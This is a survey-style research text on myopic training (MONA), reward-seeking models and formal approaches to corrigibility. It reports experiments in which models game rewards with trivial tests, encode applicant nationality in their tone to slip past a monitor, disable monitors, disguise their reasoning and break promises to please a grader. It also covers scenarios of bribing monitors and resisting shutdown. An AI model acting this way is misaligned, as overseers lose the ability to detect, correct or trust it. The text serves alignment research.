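Experiments have mostly tested myopic training, because developers can set it directly. The early paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) used a small test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an action that raises reward now lowers it later. A model that gives up reward now shows non-myopic behavior that would not be visible if episodes could not affect each other. One possible cause is population-based training, which trains several models side by side and keeps the best performers. Even if each update uses only present reward, this selection can favor a model that sets up later gains. One reply to Xu and Hubinger cites this work to argue that rewarding myopic behavior is unlikely to produce myopic models, and that training will probably have to target the model's internal mechanisms.

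Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a newer method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it, so a model can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later cheat possible. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reinforces each action only for

**immediate reward + the overseer's approval**

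The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its bad code scored well. With MONA, the measured score was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

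In the second experiment, the model rewrote simulated loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with the same figures, it mentioned "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this model's performance but did not affect the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as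 well as is possible without using nationality.

In the third environment, a simple grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. One version of the loan experiment based approval on the decision a frozen model made next. The trained model soon learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summary, and the cheating came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect.

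The method also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will earn less reward than an ordinary one almost by definition. It would probably never have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that baffled top players in a 2016 Go match, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still present it as a way to remove the incentive for multi-step cheating that an overseer cannot detect, but their team has since shifted its focus to aligning current Gemini models.

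These results are good evidence that myopic training removes one incentive to cheat, at least in short tasks, but they do not show that the trained models think myopically. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training objective creates no incentive to use an action to control later states or rewards, but they add that this does not rule out multi-step cheating. A model might still cheat because of dispositions it acquired elsewhere in its training.

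### Models that seek reward

A model trained on rewards might come to pursue reward itself. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), distinguishes several versions of this. One kind pursues high reward over the whole episode. Another, the "return-on-the-action seeker", pursues only the return that reinforces its current action, which is the reward that follows, with later rewards usually counting for less. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, the two behave identically, so training cannot select between them. MONA gives each action its own approval, which favors the second kind, though it may produce neither.

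Mallen thinks the second kind might be safer, since it would be nearly impossible to take over the world in one action. The AI would have to cooperate across several actions, and by the last ones, once it controlled the reward, it would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier ones. But doing so would require giving up almost nothing by then, so it could be enough for the AI to care even slightly about its other actions. This is close to the deal in the button problem, and Mallen is not much reassured by the obstacles to it.

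Caring only about current reward makes a model easier to catch. Developers could run an "honest test", truthfully offering the model control of its own training in an isolated environment. A model that wants only current reward should accept, even though it knows that the developers may then not deploy it. This supports Hubinger's argument, since such a model won't give up reward now to protect its future. However, the model has to believe the offer, and training against the test may teach it not to. Such training could also select for models that behave well when tested because they want to keep their influence. Mallen also expects myopic goals to be unstable, because a model has less reason to preserve them. Even a slight long-term goal may displace them as the model reflects during deployment, and a check at the end of training would miss this change.

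A distant party might also influence a myopic model by promising to reward it, a question Mallen examines in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026). Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that outsiders might be able to offer such incentives without breaking into the AI company. For instance, an AI planning a takeover could promise to reward a monitor afterwards for letting its actions through. Mallen is unsure whether this would work, since the monitor might be too myopic to care. One suggested precaution is to delete the monitor's transcripts so that nobody can train on them later. A model that cares only about matching a particular person's answer would be indifferent to the promise, which is a reason to prefer that kind of myopia to caring about current reward.

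In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking in real models. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader (the automated process that scores the model) that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

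They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar change on a test about falsifying records. The late versions also sided with the grader more than the early ones did on questions of coding style, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

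To check the method, the team applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what the grader rewards, but this doesn't show whether the model is myopic. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. The first could be perfectly myopic and the second deceptively aligned, yet either would break the promise when it thought the grader wanted it to. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to change what the model believes about the later consequences of pleasing the grader, such as whether the verdict can still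 lead to the model being modified.

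## Corrigibility as the condition

A corrigible model may plan far ahead and have the wrong goals, but people can still change those goals or shut the model down. This makes corrigibility attractive as an acceptability condition, because developers would not have to get everything else right the first time. But researchers use the word for several properties, and an overseer would have to look for something different inside the network for each one.

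### Four properties with one name

Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in 2015. Their formal version describes an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They also wanted agents to be honest with people and to repair broken safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates these broader requirements from shutdown. It also drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage such a request.

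Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, to describe an AI that helps people find and correct mistakes in it, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. He expects an act-based agent to behave this way because it acts on people's short-term preferences, including those about the agent itself. For example, people prefer an agent that turns off when they press the off button, so the agent would turn off.

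An agent with instrumental corrigibility shares people's long-term values and accepts correction because correction serves those values. Christiano considers this fragile, since even a slight difference in values could make the agent and the overseer adversaries. An agent may also be corrigible because it is indifferent to being modified or shut down and so has no reason to resist.

In August 2019 Hubinger objected that existing accounts of corrigibility gave an overseer too little to verify. He wanted a mechanistic property, so he asked what each kind of corrigibility would look like inside a model. He admitted that he had no definition of act-based corrigibility he was happy with.

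### A pointer to what people want

Hubinger starts with a model that has learned what people want as part of its picture of the world, and whose own objective refers, or "points", to that knowledge. An overseer would have to find the knowledge, then confirm that the model's planning aims at it.

A small error in the pointer can do a lot of damage. Suppose an assistant's objective points to what its user will write on a feedback form instead of what the user wants. The two agree as long as the assistant cannot influence the form. A more capable assistant could fill in the form itself, and would then have a reason to resist anyone who tried to correct the pointer.

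Hubinger's remedy is to point only to people's short-term preferences. These include wanting the model to understand them better, so a roughly correct pointer would lead the model to improve the pointer. For this to work, the model must be willing to correct its own prior about people's preferences. A Bayesian reasoner uses evidence to update from its prior and has no obvious reason to replace the prior itself. What Hubinger calls a pre-prior could give it one. This is a more basic belief that people's own assumptions about their short-term preferences are better than the model's, much as a person might trust someone else's judgment on a subject more than their own.

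He expects most training to favor pre-priors, because they help a model correct its biases. That is a reason to expect some self-correction, but a weaker reason to expect deference to people, because a model might find that its own statistics about human behavior correct its biases better than people do.

The off-switch game, a simple mathematical model of shutdown, has a similar weakness. An agent in the game that is unsure what a person wants lets the person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence about what would be best. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result degrades if the agent is overconfident or the person is irrational, and that an agent with a wrong prior may remain incorrigible. An overseer would therefore have to check the agent's prior as well as whether the agent defers.

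Wei Dai challenged Hubinger to define short-term preferences and to show how a model could verifiably learn only those. Dai guessed that Christiano meant things like "gain resources" and "keep me in control", but people can misjudge both. Someone may not recognize a valuable resource, and so have no short-term preference for getting more of it. Someone may also lose control without noticing when an AI's argument changes their mind.

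Dai also doubted that such a model could compete, because it would be limited to its user's understanding of which short-term gains serve long-term goals, while other AIs might use a superhuman understanding. If developers let the model use its own better understanding, the overseer has to judge whether it has understood the user's long-term goals correctly, which is the problem that short-term preferences were supposed to avoid.

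Christiano's 2017 post offers a partial answer. A model does not need an accurate picture of someone's preferences to predict that they want the off button to work and do not want to be lied to. This covers the clear cases, but in Dai's examples the person would not object because they would not notice.

### Indifference as a stop-gradient

Hubinger's account of indifference is the easiest to state in terms of a model's internals. Suppose a model plans by searching its world model for actions with good results. A stop-gradient is a part of that world model that the model does not try to influence when it plans. The model could predict that developers will modify it, but it would never choose an action because of how the action affects that modification. The overseer would look for any way the model's planning could take this effect into account.

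Hubinger argues that such stop-gradients may be fairly common. For example, an agent that cares about the world will correct its beliefs to match the world rather than change the world to match its beliefs. A navigation system whose map lacks a bridge would update the map rather than demolish the bridge. However, training favors this stop-gradient because accurate beliefs help with almost any task. An agent gets no such general benefit from leaving its own shutdown out of its planning, so the example shows that stop-gradients are possible, but not that training would produce the one developers need.

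Indifference doesn't guarantee safety either. An indifferent model might take its off switch apart for materials, since it has no reason to protect the switch. It might also search for a policy, such as a program to run a factory, and choose one that is not indifferent. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". He suggests that the model should prefer policies with the same stop-gradient, and that the overseer should verify that the model's search enforces this preference. The model would then have to recognize a stop-gradient in every policy it considers, so it would face the same inspection problem as the overseer.

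Hubinger would use the stop-gradient mainly to produce myopia. If it blocks all planning beyond the current answer, the model is myopic and, he argues, not deceptively aligned. He would combine this with a task he considers safe, such as imitating a person who consults the model, and use ordinary adversarial training against other failures. Indifference then gives the overseer a way to check for myopia, but the objections to myopia still apply.

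### Does a nearly corrigible model correct itself?

Christiano argues that developers do not have to make an agent perfectly corrigible. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, mistakes included, but a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's. Even if it knows the overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the next version to know them better. Errors should therefore shrink from one version to the next, and Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this happens a "broad basin of attraction". He also argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the plan, so corrigibility should get easier as models become more capable.

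If this is right, the acceptability condition could be approximate. But Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility can fail on unfamiliar inputs and does not adequately protect against such failures, so he looks to adversarial training for that protection. He also did not expect anyone to specify corrigibility in a simple and algorithmically useful way, and gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept people could state in advance. Hubinger's approach needs something like that concept, because an overseer cannot search a network for a property that nobody can describe.

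In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) argues that the basin is just an abstract way of describing how engineers test a system, find faults and fix them, and that this process stops helping once the visible faults are gone. Gillen compares it to building a new kind of ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Tests on the lake will reveal leaks and drag, but to prepare for the storm the builders need a theory of waves, salt and rust. The storm corresponds to an AI's situation after it has run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does.

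One of Gillen's examples is a mind that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would pass every test while people knew more than it did, but its deference would fade as it learned. Training against the problems developers noticed might only teach the model to pass the tests. Gillen thinks this approach is "near guaranteed to fail".

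One commenter asked why a model could not report such problems as it met them, while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that this could work for the imagined overseer, where the change might be gradual, but thought that most such changes are sudden, just as people usually realize all at once that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter answered that people often take a long time to change, and that religious people tend to lose their faith in stages. Gillen called this a decent analogy, comparing developers to a pastor who tries to reverse the process, and accepted that developers might sometimes succeed. So "near guaranteed" looks too strong, since the claim depends on how suddenly models would change, which nobody knows yet.

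Another commenter argued that a good Bayesian learner always remains correctable. If it sees evidence that would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence under its current beliefs, it should look for a new explanation, such as that it has misunderstood what people want. Gillen replied that once the model has learned all it can about what people want, it will learn nothing new from further corrections and have no more reason to obey them. The commenter agreed but thought this reasonable, because by then the model would know people's values at least as well as they do. An overseer could rely on this only after checking that the model was not confidently wrong about those values.

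Gillen would be more optimistic if we had both tools that reveal an AI's beliefs and desires and enough knowledge of its structure to verify that the tools had found the real ones. This is close to what Hubinger asked for in 2019. If Gillen is right, corrigibility still needs a mechanistic check, and the basin of corrigibility does not make a rough check good enough.

### Making correction the only goal

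Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, because other goals might gradually crowd it out. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), the model's overriding objective is to empower a designated person to understand, guide and correct it. Such a model would accept shutdown, report its own possible flaws and ask for advice before irreversible decisions. The paper describes planned tests on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters but reports no results. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) acknowledges that verifying whether an AI is genuinely corrigible is a major open question.

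One planned training method was to reward a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility. Harms had proposed such a measure, based on a person's power, but later found that it rewards an AI for ruining the world. The measure draws two sets of values at random, scores outcomes by the first, and assumes that the person actually holds the second. The person's power is the score when their instructions express the first set minus the score when they express the second.

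Suppose an outcome scores 1 if it serves the first set, 0 if it serves unrelated values, and −1 if the world is ruined. An AI that always follows instructions gets 1 − 0 = 1. An AI that follows instructions only when they do not match the person's real values, and ruins the world when they do, gets 1 − (−1) = 2. People's instructions usually match their values, so the AI with the higher score would ruin the world in deployment.

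Harms now advises keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. Dropping the subtraction is the obvious fix, but an AI with ambiguous instructions might then accumulate power until someone resolved the ambiguity.

After discussions with Gillen, Harms also withdrew some of the support for the basin argument. Two models may be almost equally corrigible but have very different internals, so a nearly corrigible network might need a new architecture to become fully corrigible. Conversely, a small change to a network may greatly change how corrigible it is, the same worry Hubinger had about the width of the buffer. Harms now expects the signs of trouble to disappear well before the trouble does. Harms still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, because a near miss might be recoverable.

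### Putting deference before the task

Some researchers have tried to prove that an agent with the right objective would be corrigible. Orseau and Armstrong showed that repeated interruptions need not distort what some learning algorithms learn. *The Veto Variable* notes that their guarantee holds only for those algorithms and only in the limit, so it does not cover an arbitrary trained agent.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five utility parts, in order of priority:

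1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or for shutting itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be met, such as keeping the power supply running.
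5. **The task:** ordinary reward, within fixed limits.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that the task cannot outweigh the safety terms. For example, with invented weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and a task reward between −1 and 1, acting without approval moves the deference term from +10 to −10, a loss of 20. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so it waits for approval.

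Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round of an off-switch game in which the person and the agent may have different information. In this game, an agent that maximizes the sum waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can. The second theorem allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning, and the chance of a violation is then at most proportional to those errors. The third extends this result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, provided the new agents inherit the same five parts.

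The third theorem assumes that each safety margin exceeds anything the agent could gain in all later rounds. Given how Nayebi defines the margins, this is possible only if the agent values each round less than one-ninth as much as the round before, which makes it close to myopic. The bound on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with each added round. If each round counts for a tenth of the one before, the bound for ten rounds is over a billion times the bound for one, so even tiny errors would make the bound useless.

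Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. To show that his agent is beneficial, he has to assume a vigilant person who switches it off whenever that looks better than letting it act. Corrigibility alone does not meet the basic acceptability requirement, because the agent's safety also depends on the person overseeing it.

The theorems describe an agent that maximizes this sum, or nearly does, so an overseer would have to establish that a trained network does the same. Nayebi suggests measurements for language models, such as the probability of a token that stops the output as a signal of deference, and factual tests for truthfulness. Developers could use these as training signals, but a good score would not show what the network's goals are. In a 2026 workshop version, Nayebi adds a penalty on the agent for changing its own values, and says that in practice designers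 would hard-code those values. Nobody knows how to do this for a large network that gets its goals from training.

Nayebi's verification results are more directly relevant to an overseer. If someone may have altered the agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will ever violate corrigibility, by the same halting-problem argument that rules out a perfect detector of deception. If the overseer checks only a fixed number of steps, a randomized algorithm can decide the question in practical time, and developers can prove the answer without revealing the model's weights. But this check applies only to a given agent in a given environment. It does not cover misbehavior that occurs after the last step checked or in a situation nobody can construct, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048.

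### Rewarding a model as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts changes. The machine learning conference ICML included *Corrigibility Transformation* in its 2026 program. The construction first lets the agent refuse updates at no cost. Hudson's earlier post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, describes this as replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The agent then has no reason to spend effort on disabling the button. For each action, the agent next predicts how much reward the original goal would bring if it took the action and refused all updates. It receives this amount at once, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts:

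**reward = predicted value of the action if updates are refused + bonus for accepting updates**

Suppose a robot can earn 10 by going straight to its target, or 9 by first making a detour to disable a shutdown signal. With a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting shutdown earns 11, while the detour earns at most 10. The robot is also myopic, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. It also assumes that disrupting the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. An extended version penalizes the creation of agents that are not corrigible, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create them. This leaves open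 much of Hubinger's problem of forwarding the guarantee, since a search inside a network does not provide such a list.

In the first experiment, a small simulated agent had to cross two tiles that each triggered shutdown 90% of the time. It was supposed to accept shutdown from the tile that was an authorized shutdown channel and disable the other. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted authorized shutdown 89% of the time when both tiles were active and 92% when only the authorized one was, close to the 90% maximum expected. With every other method, the rate was below 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown disabled the authorized signal instead in 63% and 80% of runs.

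In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit triggered an update to their goal. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95% to 98% of updates, compared with about 5% under standard training. A large reward for accepting updates worked about as well when fruit was plentiful, but less well when it was scarce.

Hudson also tested three language models on 64 coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt based on the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, but the models still cheated about as often.

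But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop mainly shows that they followed an explicit instruction. Hudson did not train the language models on the transformed goal or examine their internals, and suggests that training might make them learn the goal more robustly.

A trained version might give an overseer a little more to inspect. Hudson proposes a separate output, called a critic, that predicts the reward for each action if updates are refused. An overseer could compare those predictions with what happens, but would still have to show that the part of the network that chooses actions is pursuing the transformed goal.
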